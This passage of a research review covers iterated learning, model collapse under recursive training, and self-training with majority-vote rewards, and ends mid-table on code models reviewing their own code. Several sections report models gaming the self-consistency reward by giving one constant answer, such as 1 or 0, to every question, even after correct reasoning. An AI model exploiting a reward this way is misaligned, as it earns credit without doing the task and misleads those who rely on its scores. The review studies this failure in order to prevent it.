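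Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, analysed a chain of learners who follow the rules of probability. Each learner has the same prior p(h) over possible languages h. The learner hears data d, computes the posterior p(h | d), draws one language from it at random, and uses that language to produce data for the next learner. After many generations, the probability that a learner speaks a given language equals that language's prior probability, whatever the first learner spoke.

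The proof takes one line. If one learner's language h comes from the prior, the probability that the next learner speaks h′ is

Σ_d p(h′ | d) · Σ_h p(d | h) · p(h) = Σ_d p(h′ | d) · p(d) = p(h′)

The prior is therefore a fixed point. The chain converges to it from any starting point, as long as there is no language, or group of languages, that later learners can never leave.

Suppose there are two languages, A and B, and the learners' prior gives A a probability of 80%. Each learner hears a single sentence, which is typical of the speaker's language 90% of the time. If the first speaker uses B, the chance that a learner speaks A is 37% after one generation, 57% after two and 68% after three, and it approaches 80%. If sentences are typical 99% of the time, the chance rises more slowly, reaching only 5% after one generation, but it still approaches 80%.

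EM behaves so differently partly because every round returns to the same observed text. In iterated learning, each learner sees only what the previous one produced, so information about the original language fades until only the prior remains. In one simple model in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016), with n possible languages and a fixed amount of data per generation, the chain stops learning anything new after on the order of log n × log log n rounds, so having many more possible languages delays this only slightly.

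The result changes if learners pick the most probable language instead of drawing one at random. In the example with 90% typical sentences, such a learner always adopts the language its sentence is typical of. Over many generations, each language is spoken half the time, and the 80% prior has no effect. With a prior of 95%, every learner chooses the first language whatever the sentence, and the second dies out in one generation. Griffiths and Kalish show that this version of the chain corresponds to a variant of EM, and that its outcome depends on both the prior and how much information passes between generations.

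For a language model, the whole distribution over text that training produces corresponds to the language, and the model's biases before it is trained on the round's data correspond to the prior. If each round restarts from the same base model, the prior includes everything that model learned in pretraining, so a chain without outside information should drift back towards the base model's biases.

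Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, proved that the result of Griffiths and Kalish holds for language models if a model learning from examples in its prompt behaves approximately like a Bayesian learner. Under this assumption, repeated rounds steadily strengthen the model's existing biases. Their experiments passed examples from one prompt to the next without changing the model's weights, which keeps the prior fixed, as the theory requires. Self-training changes the weights, so it needs a separate test.

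In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B for ten generations, each time starting from the original base model and training on 50,000 passages written by the previous generation. The share of regular forms in a set of 200 English verbs rose steadily from 62% to 87%, and by the third generation the models were writing "wringed" for "wrung". The theory predicts this kind of change for learners who favour simple rules.

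They also measured how closely sentences' similarity in meaning matched their similarity in grammatical structure, which linguists call compositionality. The table gives the values for LLaMA-2.

| Training data | At the start | Generation 3 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text, no filter | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Artificially regular text, no filter | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Natural text, best 70% of passages kept | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.48 |

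The first two chains started far apart and ended close together, as we would expect if they shared a prior. But in the chain that started from natural text, the value fell from 0.38 to 0.31 over the last three generations, so it had not yet reached a fixed point. The chains could be converging to the same value, or their values could cross and move apart again.

Guo and colleagues argue that the rise before the fall is distinctive evidence for iterated learning, since a general loss of quality would only lower the measure. They used the regular text to rule out that the early rise came from removing irregularities in natural text, but the measure rose by just 0.02 with that text, so this control is not very strong. Ren and colleagues' theory of steady strengthening would not suggest a rise and fall either. Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to the change in weights. Another possibility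 is that one bias grows steadily, and that a little of it increases compositionality while a lot reduces it.

The filter had a clearer effect. With a random 70% of passages kept, the measure ended at 0.33, no better than with all of them. Keeping only the passages that a larger model judged to convey their content clearly held the measure at 0.48. The judge adds information that the chain cannot supply, and the chain stays near what the judge accepts, much as the regression estimates of Yi and colleagues do.

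### Restarting, continuing and changing the rules

The theorems assume that every round applies the same operation, but developers often change it. One important choice is whether to restart from the same model or continue from the latest one. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave models a trait, such as superstitious optimism or a low opinion of humanity, by training them on a small set of examples. They then trained each new model on its predecessor's output and had GPT-4o-mini rate the trait's strength.

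When every round restarted from the initial model, the trait usually stayed at the same level or faded. With plenty of data, it lasted for at least 20 rounds. In one set of experiments, where the models wrote free-form documents, it grew markedly in only 12 of 270 runs. This growth was also sensitive to small changes in the initial data. A superstitious trait grew after training on 24 initial examples but faded almost to nothing with 26.

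These results fit a chain whose prior is the initial model. That model lacks the trait, so the trait should fade, and should fade slowly when each round uses a lot of data. The results fit less well with the idea that every chain amplifies bias, unless that idea is limited to biases the base model already has. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang (2025) found such amplification in GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, whose output leaned further to the political right with each generation, even under training methods that reduced model collapse.

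Roe and colleagues got a different result when they combined continuing from the latest model with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to make one response more probable and another less. The preferred responses came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model. Traits grew reliably, in some runs to an extreme, because each round moved the model further from the initial one and nothing counteracted this. When each round restarted from the initial model, the growth mostly disappeared.

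A loop can also change its verifier. The theorem of Yi and colleagues needs a fixed centre, but when a model judges its own output, training changes its judgements and so moves the point it is approaching. If developers switch base models between rounds, the prior changes too. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's article *Iterated Learning* describes the outcome for communities of learners with different biases as an open question.

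Training also differs from the theory. It picks one set of parameters that fits the data well, which is closer to choosing the most probable language than to drawing one at random, so the chain may not reproduce its prior. Methods such as BoLT and STaR also keep human text or known answers in every round, which prevents the chain from losing the original language in the way Griffiths and Kalish describe.

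Finally, most loops run for only a few rounds, while many of these results describe the limit after very many rounds. In the two-language example with 99% typical sentences, the chance that a learner speaks the first language eventually reaches 80%, but it is 18% after four generations. Someone who stopped then would probably conclude that the original language was surviving well.

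## Model collapse: how rare content and variety disappear

A chain of models can lose phrases from its original language because each model trains on only a finite sample of its predecessor's output. Suppose a phrase has a probability of 0.001 and the next training set contains 1,000 samples. The phrase appears once on average, but the chance that it never appears is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. If it doesn't appear, a model that copies the frequencies in its training set gives it a probability of zero, so no later sample will contain it.

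Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculated how long a word lasts when every round replaces the whole corpus with an equally large sample from such a model. A word that occurs λ times in the original corpus survives k rounds with a probability of at least 1 − exp(−λ/k). A sharper version of their formula gives these approximate chances of survival, for words that make up a small part of a large corpus:

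| Occurrences in the original corpus | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | over 99% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | over 99% | over 99% | 86% |

A word that is ten times as common lasts about ten times as long. Eventually only one word remains, and each word's chance of being the last one equals its original probability (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*). The expected number of rounds before this happens is proportional to the sample size times the entropy of the original distribution, a measure of its variety (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025, *Position*). With a web-sized corpus, this would take trillions of rounds. But the rarest words start to disappear in the first round, and many of the distinct phrases in a corpus occur only once or twice.

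### Shrinking spread

Continuous data lose variety too. Suppose each round fits a bell curve to 100 samples by maximum likelihood, then draws 100 new ones from it. On average, the fitted variance is 99% of the variance of the distribution the samples came from, because it measures spread around the sample's own mean, which always lies closer to the samples than the true mean does. After 100 rounds, the average variance is 0.99^100, or about 37%, of the original.

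Statisticians usually correct this bias by dividing by 99 instead of 100. The variance then stays the same on average, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that it still shrinks to zero in practically every chain. For example, suppose each round multiplies the variance by either 0.5 or 1.5, with equal probability. The average factor is 1, but one round of each multiplies the variance by only 0.75. Most chains therefore shrink, while a few with very large variances keep the average up. With 100 samples per round, a typical chain keeps about 36% of its variance after 100 rounds with the correction, and about 13% without it. *Improving Fairness and Mitigating MADness in Generative Models* (2024) also finds that biased estimates speed up the loss of variety.

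The mean of the curve also drifts, because each round adds a small random error and later rounds don't steer the mean back to its original value. With the corrected variance, the root-mean-square error in the mean after 100 rounds equals one original standard deviation.

### Errors from sampling, capacity and training

Shumailov and colleagues trace collapse to three kinds of error. Sampling error occurs because the number of samples is limited, and would vanish with unlimited data. Capacity error occurs when a model is too simple for the data, as when a single bell curve has to fit data with two peaks. On its own, this error does damage only in the first round, because later models can fit the single curve exactly. Training error comes from the learning procedure, such as an optimiser's bias towards certain solutions, and can recur in every round even with unlimited data and a sufficiently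 flexible model.

Unlike a model that only copies frequencies, a neural network gives some probability to phrases missing from its training data, so a phrase that drops out of one training set may come back. For the same reason, it can produce text that nobody would write, and the next model is then trained on that text.

Sampling settings such as truncation also remove rare content in every round, however many samples the model draws. Similarly, if each round draws samples from a bell curve with 80% of the fitted variance, 11% of the original variance remains after ten rounds, even with unlimited samples.

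### The early experiments

Shumailov and colleagues made the problem widely known with an experiment in *Nature*. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia text cut into blocks of 64 tokens. The model then wrote a 64-token continuation of every block, and they trained the next model on those continuations and repeated the process. Perplexity on real Wikipedia text rose from 20 to 28. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better. When each round also included a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

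Given a prompt about the towers of English parish churches, the first model wrote about church architecture, while a model nine generations later wrote about jackrabbits with tails of various colours. Over the generations, the models produced more text to which the first model assigned a high probability, but also some that it would hardly ever have produced. Many outputs repeated phrases, so Shumailov and colleagues tried penalising repetition, but this made perplexity worse.

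The experiment doesn't isolate sampling error, because the models used beam search instead of sampling at random. The search kept the five most probable partial continuations at each step. This favoured typical text in every round, so some of the loss probably came from the search method.

Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, studied this effect in image generators trained on faces and handwritten digits. They compared three loops:

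- In the fully synthetic loop, every model after the first trained only on generated images. Both quality and variety fell, and by the tenth generation the digits were illegible.
- In the second loop, the original real images stayed in the training set. Quality and variety still fell, but more slowly.
- In the third loop, every round added new real images. With enough of them, the models stopped getting worse and settled at a level that did not depend on how good the first model was.

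Alemohammad and colleagues also biased the generators towards typical images. In the fully synthetic loop, this kept the digits legible, but variety disappeared faster, until the generator produced little more than one version of each digit.

### Replacing data or adding to it

Most early experiments discarded the previous round's data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of keeping it. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories totalling 470 million tokens. Each model then generated a new dataset of the same size. The loss on unseen original stories rose from round to round when the new data replaced the old, but stayed level or fell when they added the new data to the old.

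The growth of the training set alone could have explained the difference, so they also trained models on purely synthetic sets that grew at the same rate. Those models still got worse, though more slowly. The original stories therefore mattered, even though GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written them. "Real" data in such experiments means data from outside the loop, not necessarily data written by people.

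Linear regression shows why accumulation helps. In each round, the current model labels the data and the procedure adds fresh noise to the labels. If the new labels replace the old ones, every round adds the same amount of error, so after n rounds the error is n times that of the first model. If they accumulate, the labels from round i make up 1/i of the training set when they arrive. Their noise moves the estimate only 1/i as far, which adds 1/i² as much squared error. The total relative to the first model is

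1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n² < π²/6 ≈ 1.64

| Models trained | Replacing | Purely synthetic but growing | Accumulating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

Ott (2025) strengthens such results in *Context Collapse* by proving that individual chains collapse, not just their average, unless the amount of data grows fast enough or the loop keeps earlier data.

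Accumulation limits the damage but doesn't improve the model. The hundredth model in the table has trained on 100 times as much data as the first, but its error is 63% higher. The results also mainly concern average error, which can hide damage to rare content. If rare content makes up 0.1% of a corpus and the model's loss on it rises by 5, the average loss rises by only 0.005. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the experiment with a generator of face images, accumulation greatly slowed the decline, but the error still rose and the faces lost details such as glasses.

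### Eight meanings of collapse

Part of the dispute is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. Some define it as a rise in the average error on real data, which may be slight, sharp or without limit. Others define it as a change in the shape of the distribution, such as vanishing variance, the loss of rare content or the appearance of invented content. Another definition concerns how much a model gains from extra data.

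Two groups therefore interpreted the same result differently. Alemohammad and colleagues trained successive models on a set of real face images to which they kept adding generated ones. The distance between generated and real images doubled by the fifth generation, then levelled off. They called this a failure because the later models were worse than the first, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered it evidence that accumulation avoids collapse, because the error had stopped growing.

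A single paper can also mix definitions. Shumailov and colleagues define early collapse as the loss of rare content, but they also prove that, for bell curves, the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this growth comes from the mean drifting, not from the loss of rare content in the tails.

Schaeffer and colleagues predict that pretraining on web data will not make average performance collapse, because real text remains available as new text is added. They expect some rare content to disappear, but say it is unclear how much. Their strongest objection to the early experiments is that nobody deletes existing web data after training a model. This objection is weaker for self-training, because loops such as STaR and BoLT replace the generated part of their data in every round.

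### How much real data is enough?

Several researchers have tried to find the proportion of real data that prevents collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a proof by Bertrand and colleagues (2023) that a loop remains stable if the proportion of real data stays above some minimum, the first model is good enough and each model continues training from the previous one's parameters. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Schaeffer and colleagues object that developers of the largest models don't start from the previous model's parameters, although some self-training loops do.

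Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion, often called strong model collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues describe it as collapse that persists unless the synthetic share of the training data shrinks to zero. According to Ott, a synthetic share of 0.1% is enough to cause it.

A simple average shows how such a small share can matter in theory. Suppose the true value is 10 and a synthetic source gives values that average 9. If 10% of the data are synthetic, the estimate approaches 9.9 instead of 10, however much data is added in the same proportions. With 0.1% synthetic data, it approaches 9.999, which still leaves an error, but one too small to matter for most purposes. Whether a small synthetic share does noticeable harm therefore depends on how wrong the synthetic data are.

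The synthetic source in this example never improves. In a self-training loop, it is usually the latest model, which may have learned from new real data. *From Collapse to Improvement* analyses this case for a simplified language model that learns how often each token follows a given context. In every round, a share α of the training data comes fresh from the true distribution and the rest from the latest model. If every round has the same large number of samples, the squared error approaches

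first model's error / (1 − (1 − α)²)

| Share of fresh real data | Long-run error relative to the first model |
|---|---|
| 1% | 50 |
| 10% | 5.3 |
| 50% | 1.3 |
| 100% | 1 |

A small share of real data thus keeps the error from growing without limit, but still leaves a model far worse than the first. In this setting, discarding the synthetic data would increase the error further. With a 10% real share, training on the real data alone would give ten times the first model's error, because there would be a tenth as many samples. Including the synthetic data lowers this to 5.3 times, because they carry information from the real data of earlier rounds.

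If the number of samples keeps growing and the share of real data stays above some minimum, the error falls to zero. This can happen even if the share of real data shrinks, for example as 1/t in round t, provided that the sample size grows as fast as t². This is consistent with the example with a fixed source, because here the synthetic data improve as the model does. But the theory assumes that the model samples without truncation or any other bias towards typical output. Alemohammad and colleagues found in simulations that such a bias reduces the amount of synthetic data a loop can tolerate.

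*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes collapse as generally irreversible, which seems too strong for loops with fresh real data. In the formula behind the table, each round keeps at most (1 − α)² of the previous error, so with 10% real data (α = 0.1) the effect of a bad starting model falls to about 12% of its original size after ten rounds. According to *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024), a fixed set of real data slows collapse, while new information from fresh data or a verifier can prevent it.

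In *Preventing Model Collapse*, Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier theory underestimated how much human data is required because it used ordinary straight-line distance between distributions. If two models each spread their probability evenly over a different half of 10,000 possible outputs, they have no output in common, yet the distance between them is only 0.02. Marchi and colleagues use a distance that remains large in such cases, and derive a ratio of human to synthetic data that guarantees stability.

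For 100 equally likely outputs at temperature 1, the paper's formula requires about 20,000 human samples for every synthetic one, even if training is perfect. Yet under the paper's own equation for the loop, any positive share of human data pulls the model back to the human distribution in this case. The abstract calls the ratio a minimum, but the theorem proves only that it is sufficient, so developers cannot use it to work out how much human data they need.

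### Collapse caused by repeated random numbers

Theory usually predicts a slow loss of variety, but some language models have begun repeating themselves within a few rounds. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) found that a software setting can cause this. They had StableLM-2-1.6B continue 4,200 passages in each round, kept 2,100 of the continuations and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on them. They measured variety as the share of four-word sequences that were unique.

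They varied only the seed, a number that determines a program's random draws and so makes a run repeatable.

| Seed | Unique four-word sequences at the start | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One seed for all prompts, the same in every round | 98% | 15% |
| One seed for all prompts, changed every round | 98% | 96% |
| A separate seed for each prompt, the same in every round | 99.9% | 99.8% |
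| A separate seed for each prompt, changed every round | 99.9% | 99.9% |

vLLM, the program they used, chooses a token by drawing a random number for every entry in the vocabulary and picking the entry with the largest ratio of probability to random number. With a shared seed, every prompt gets the same draws, so a token that draws a very small number appears at the same position in many unrelated texts. Fine-tuning makes that token more probable. If the next round uses the same draws, the token's ratio is even larger, and the loop reinforces it again. No single text would reveal the fault, because each one is a valid sample from the original model.

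When Liu and Han gave the final model separate seeds, it recovered most of its variety, but 46% of its texts still opened with the phrase that had become dominant. With the repeated shared seed, the share of unique sequences fell to between 4.5% and 38% in seven models from five families. The collapse did not occur at temperature 0.7.

Liu and Han found signs of the same fault in the published data of one earlier collapse experiment, so some reports of rapid collapse may partly reflect a programming choice. The fault can't explain Shumailov and colleagues' result, since beam search makes no random draws. With separate seeds, five of the eight models in the study drifted slowly, but three became incoherent within three rounds even though their share of unique sequences stayed high.

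### How accurate a verifier must be

Filtering generated data can prevent collapse even when the filter makes mistakes. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out how accurate it must be for a task with two possible labels. Suppose a generator gives the wrong label with probability p, and a verifier keeps a share φ of the correct examples and ψ of the wrong ones. With unlimited data, the next model becomes perfectly accurate if correct examples outnumber wrong ones after filtering:

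(1 − p) · φ > p · ψ, or p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

Without a filter, the model learns the opposite of every correct label when more than 50% of the generator's labels are wrong. A verifier that keeps 80% of correct examples and 40% of wrong ones raises this threshold to 67%, so the generator can be wrong more often than right without causing this reversal.

To test the idea, Feng and colleagues trained a small transformer on 200,000 correct examples to predict the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices, numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space. About 20% of its answers were accurate to within 1%. A new model trained on 10 million of its unfiltered answers did worse, despite having 50 times as many examples. When a perfect filter kept only the accurate answers for training, accuracy almost doubled.

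With imperfect filters, the new model began to outperform the original at a threshold of about 65%, which corresponds to a filter that keeps every good answer and just over half of the bad ones. The formula predicts a threshold of about 80%, the generator's error rate, so the formula is only a rough guide outside the two-label case.

They also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on an eighth of 307,000 news articles with human-written summaries. The fine-tuned model then wrote summaries for all the articles. Training on a random eighth of these summaries gave a worse model than the one that wrote them. Training on the eighth that shared the most words with the human summaries gave a better model than training on all the human summaries.

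Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2 but was worse at choosing which ones to train on. Choosing the summaries to which Llama-3 gave the highest probability worked about as well as choosing at random. Llama-2's own choices worked better and produced a model that beat the original. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 chose examples that were easy to learn, and that the additional articles brought in new information. Its success therefore doesn't show that a model can prevent collapse by judging its own output when no new information enters the training loop. Feng and colleagues also tested only one round, and a filter can add its own bias over many rounds, as in the regression example of Yi and colleagues.

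### When people wrote the text and the model writes the thoughts

BoLT keeps the human text in the training set and changes only the thoughts from round to round. None of the experiments above has quite this design, so applying their results to latent thoughts is largely extrapolation.

Human text can preserve variety in the model's thoughts only where different thoughts predict the text differently. Suppose 100 passages each have two equally good explanations, A and B, and the model starts by using each half the time. Both explanations get the same importance weight, so if the loop keeps one thought per passage, chance determines how often the next model uses A. The calculation is the same as for words in a shrinking vocabulary. After 100 rounds, the chance that two randomly chosen thoughts use different explanations would fall to 37% of its original value on average, even though the human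 text had not changed.

With a million passages, the same 100 rounds would remove only 0.01% of the variety. In a large corpus, chance alone therefore does little to reduce common kinds of reasoning, but rarer kinds are more easily lost. If a method of reasoning suits only ten passages, and the model uses it a tenth of the time on each, it will be missing from 35% of rounds. Later rounds may recover the method if each one restarts from the base model, but they are less likely to if each continues from the latest model.

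Truncation, low temperatures and shared seeds would reduce the variety of thoughts, as they do with other generated text. The likelihood might not show this loss, because it stays the same if a model replaces many equally good wordings with one. Test accuracy could even rise for a while, since a model with one reliable method can do well on familiar problems.

Of these studies, the news experiment is the closest to training on inferred thoughts, because it paired human-written articles with generated summaries. Even with real articles, quality fell when the summaries were unfiltered, but the experiment measured word overlap with human summaries, not the variety of the generated ones. Reinforcement learning with known answers provides more direct evidence of lost variety. Yue and colleagues found that models trained this way scored lower than their base models when both had many attempts.

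Researchers could measure the effect in a loop like BoLT by sampling many thoughts for the same passages in every round and counting the different methods of reasoning. Counting unique phrases would not be enough, because the incoherent models in Liu and Han's study scored well on that measure.

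## Errors that grow when the model grades itself

Model collapse removes rare content because a finite sample can miss it, and larger samples slow the loss. Self-training can also make errors more common. A wrong output that passes selection becomes training data, so the next model produces it more often and it becomes more likely to pass again. Larger samples do not prevent this, because they only make it more certain that the model's most probable answer is selected, even when that answer is wrong.

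### A vote on 100 questions

In majority voting, a model's most common final answer to a question becomes the label, and training rewards every response that ends in it.

Suppose a model faces 100 questions. On 70 of them it gives the right answer with probability 0.6. On the other 30 it gives the right answer with probability 0.3 and one particular wrong answer with probability 0.6. Its accuracy is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 51%. With enough samples, the vote picks the right answer on the 70 questions and the wrong one on the 30, so 70% of the labels are correct. If each round doubles the odds of the majority answer against all the others, the model changes like this:

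| Rounds completed | Average agreement with the vote | Accuracy on all 100 questions | Accuracy on the 30 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 51% | 30% |
| 1 | 75% | 58% | 19% |
| 2 | 86% | 63% | 11% |
| 3 | 92% | 66% | 6% |
| Many | 100% | 70% | 0% |

This process is sharpening, with the vote as the score. Overall accuracy rises in every round, but the model also repeats its wrong answers to the 30 questions more often, until it gives them every time. At the start, ten attempts at one of those questions would include the right answer 97% of the time. That falls to 45% after three rounds and eventually to zero.

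Accuracy never falls in this example, because the calculation treats each question separately. Accuracy also stayed high when Shafayat and colleagues trained a model by majority vote on just the 30 problems of one mathematics competition. The votes soon became nearly unanimous, and the researchers suggest that the model then had nothing left to learn from so few problems.

But a model can also earn the full reward by giving one answer, say 1, to every question. All its samples agree, so every response matches the vote, although almost none is correct.

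### One answer to everything

Longer training on more problems can lead to a collapse in accuracy, as it did after an initial rise in the main run by Shafayat and colleagues. That run trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO, a set of 17,398 competition problems, with 16 problems in each step. Accuracy peaked at 400 to 600 steps, when the model had trained once on roughly half of the problems. At the peak, accuracy was about double the base model's and about 75% of the answer-key run's final accuracy.

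As accuracy fell and the reward for agreement jumped, the KL divergence from the base model also rose sharply, which means the model's output distribution had quickly become very different. After 1,200 steps, it ended its responses with the answer 1, whatever the question. When asked how many perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5, it wrote only the word "espionage" and the answer 1.

A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO. On the easier MATH problems, the 7-billion-parameter model collapsed only after more than two passes through the training set. Shafayat and colleagues argue that we should expect a model to learn the constant answer whenever this is easier than learning to solve the problems. The collapse may start with problems the model cannot solve, where common guesses such as 0 and 1 will sometimes win the vote. The model uses the same parameters for every question,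 so each win makes that guess more likely on other questions, and therefore more likely to win again.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, pointed out that a model could exploit majority voting by answering 0 to every mathematics problem. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found a model doing this with science questions. They trained Qwen2.5-3B by majority vote, and it improved for a while before collapsing after about 500 steps. At step 846, it correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. Because every sample ended in 0, the response received the full reward. Its reasoning was still coherent, unlike that of the "espionage" response.

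In Rahman and colleagues' tests, only models specialised in mathematics improved steadily with majority voting. Rewarding a model for its own confidence led to collapse in every setting. But the model Shafayat and colleagues trained was also specialised in mathematics, so specialisation does not rule out collapse on hard problems or in long runs.

### When wrong votes still help

This training can work even though many of the labels are wrong. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that the number of wrong labels matters less than whether they push the model in the same direction.

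Training by majority vote can correct a wrong majority answer only because training on one question also affects the model's answers to others. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base this way for 20 steps and then tested it on hard problems outside its training set. The base model's majority answer had been wrong on 66 of them. After training, the majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as would change through resampling alone.

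The explanation is that a training step adds together the pushes from all the questions in a batch and applies the total to one set of parameters. With 64 to 128 questions in a batch, a question's own push accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong label is therefore outvoted by the rest of the batch unless many wrong labels push the same way. If B pushes have a typical size s and an average alignment ρ, which is 0 for unrelated directions and 1 for identical pushes, their sum has size

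s · √(B · (1 + (B − 1) · ρ))

A larger batch greatly reduces unrelated errors relative to the useful signal, but hardly reduces shared ones. Suppose 30% of the labels are wrong, the useful pushes have an alignment of 0.02, and all pushes are the same size. With 100 questions, the total error is 32% as large as the useful signal if the errors are unrelated, and 47% as large if they have an alignment of 0.04. With 10,000 questions, these figures fall to 4% and 42%.

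To test this, Wilson and colleagues took one set of responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base and changed only the rewards. In one version they reversed rewards at random, and in another they reversed those of the longest correct responses and the shortest wrong ones first. They then compared the direction of the expected update with the one given by correct labels. A value of 1 in this comparison means the directions are the same, though estimates can slightly exceed 1 by chance.

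| Source of the rewards | Responses with the wrong reward | Agreement with the correct direction |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Random reversals | 20% | 1.01 |
| Reversals by length | 20% | 0.29 |
| Reversals by length | 31% | −0.13 |

On all five models tested, the expected update from majority voting pointed in the correct direction, within the margin of error. This result depends on the errors being specific to individual questions. Wilson and colleagues expect voting to fail where the same underlying error affects many questions, or where questions are repeated so often that their errors accumulate. They recommend new and varied questions, with labels from the current model. Their account is compatible with the collapse, because a constant answer is the extreme case of a shared error.

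Rahman and colleagues also found that some models tolerate many wrong labels. They replaced correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models still improved at mathematics and science when up to 70% of the labels were wrong, but Llama models got worse results once half were wrong. Wilson and colleagues note that Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness, so the Qwen results need some caution.

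The analysis by Wilson and colleagues covers only the early part of training. Their 20 steps used about as many responses as 160 steps in Shafayat and colleagues' experiment, where accuracy peaked at 400 steps or later. Even within those 20 steps, the answer-key run improved more than the self-graded run. With 64 votes per problem, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 74.7% to 84.5% with the answer key and to 77.2% with self-grading. Over the nine steps they examined most closely, errors from different steps added up slightly faster than unrelated errors would. If that continued, a small shared error could eventually become a large one.

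### Remedies that keep the model as grader

Stopping early is the simplest remedy. In the experiment by Shafayat and colleagues, accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every held-out test. Checking the model on 1% of DAPO, or about 170 problems with known answers, was enough to find a good stopping point. Stopping there preserves the best model but does not make it improve further.

Models could train for longer without collapsing when the questions were easier. Shafayat and colleagues kept the third of DAPO on which the base model's votes agreed most, which they could identify without an answer key. Accuracy did not collapse in three passes through these problems and reached about the same level as training on all of DAPO with correct answers. The same subset also prevented collapse in the 14-billion-parameter model. However, agreement soon reached about 90%, which left little reward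 to gain by cheating but also little to learn from. They warn that longer training could still cause a collapse.

In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried two ways of separating the grader from the model being trained. The first uses a larger model to rephrase each question. The vote on the original question supplies the label for the rephrased one, and vice versa. This penalises answers that depend on the wording, but a model that gave the same answer to every question would still receive the full reward.

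The second method takes the vote from a teacher, a separate copy of the model. Each training step moves the teacher's parameters towards the student's, by about 1% of the difference at first and much less later. If the student begins to answer 1 to everything, it gains nothing unless the teacher does the same. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH-500 after training on each of two problem sets.

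| Source of the labels | Trained on MATH | Trained on DAPO |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.2 | 71.2 |
| Majority vote | 77.4 | 73.4 |
| Vote on rephrased question | 78.8 | 73.8 |
| Vote by slow teacher | 78.0 | 77.8 |
| Both methods | 78.6 | 79.2 |
| Answer key | 78.6 | 83.6 |

On MATH, the differences between the trained models are too small to rank them, since one point is only five problems. On DAPO, rephrasing hardly helped and training still collapsed. The slow teacher kept training stable, but using the answer key still worked clearly better. These runs lasted about 300 steps, so they do not show how long a slow teacher can prevent collapse.

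A grader that never changes is also stable. Shafayat and colleagues computed all the votes once from the base model and got results comparable to normal majority voting, without the instability. But in the vote example, a fixed grader would keep the same 30 wrong labels throughout. Wilson and colleagues found that fixed labels produced much less of the useful update than labels from the current model, despite being nearly as accurate. Updating the grader slowly is the best-supported compromise. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues found that a slowly updated grader beat a fixed one on MATH-500 by 1.6 to 4.8 points with both models they compared.

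Zhang, Yao and colleagues instead grade the reasoning that leads to the answer. After each step, they measure how probable the model finds each candidate answer. A response receives a higher reward if its own final answer becomes the most probable early and stays so, a pattern that was more common in correct responses. Trained with this reward, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 51.2% on MATH-500, close to the 51.8% it reached when trained with an answer key. But a model that expected to answer 0 from the first step would be perfectly consistent even if 0 were wrong. A separate bonus for unusual reasoning discourages this, but the good test scores do not show that the method withstands long training.

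Outside information can also help when the model receives it before the self-training loop starts. Rahman and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on 43,500 problems with worked reasoning. Majority voting then improved the model, whereas it had not improved the standard instruction-tuned version. Preparing the model with final solutions alone did not work.

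### Code models reviewing their own code

*When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) compares self-review with fixed external checks by putting four code models through five rounds of writing programs and training on them. Without review, any program could enter the next training set. One fixed check accepted programs that compiled, and the other accepted programs that were long enough and not too repetitive. In self-review, the model kept either the quarter of its programs to which it assigned the highest probability, or the quarter for which it gave the word "good" the highest probability relative to "bad". The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved on HumanEval+, a Python benchmark, using the better fixed check and the better form of self-review for that model.

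| Model | Start | No review | Fixed check | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 17.1 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 10.4 |
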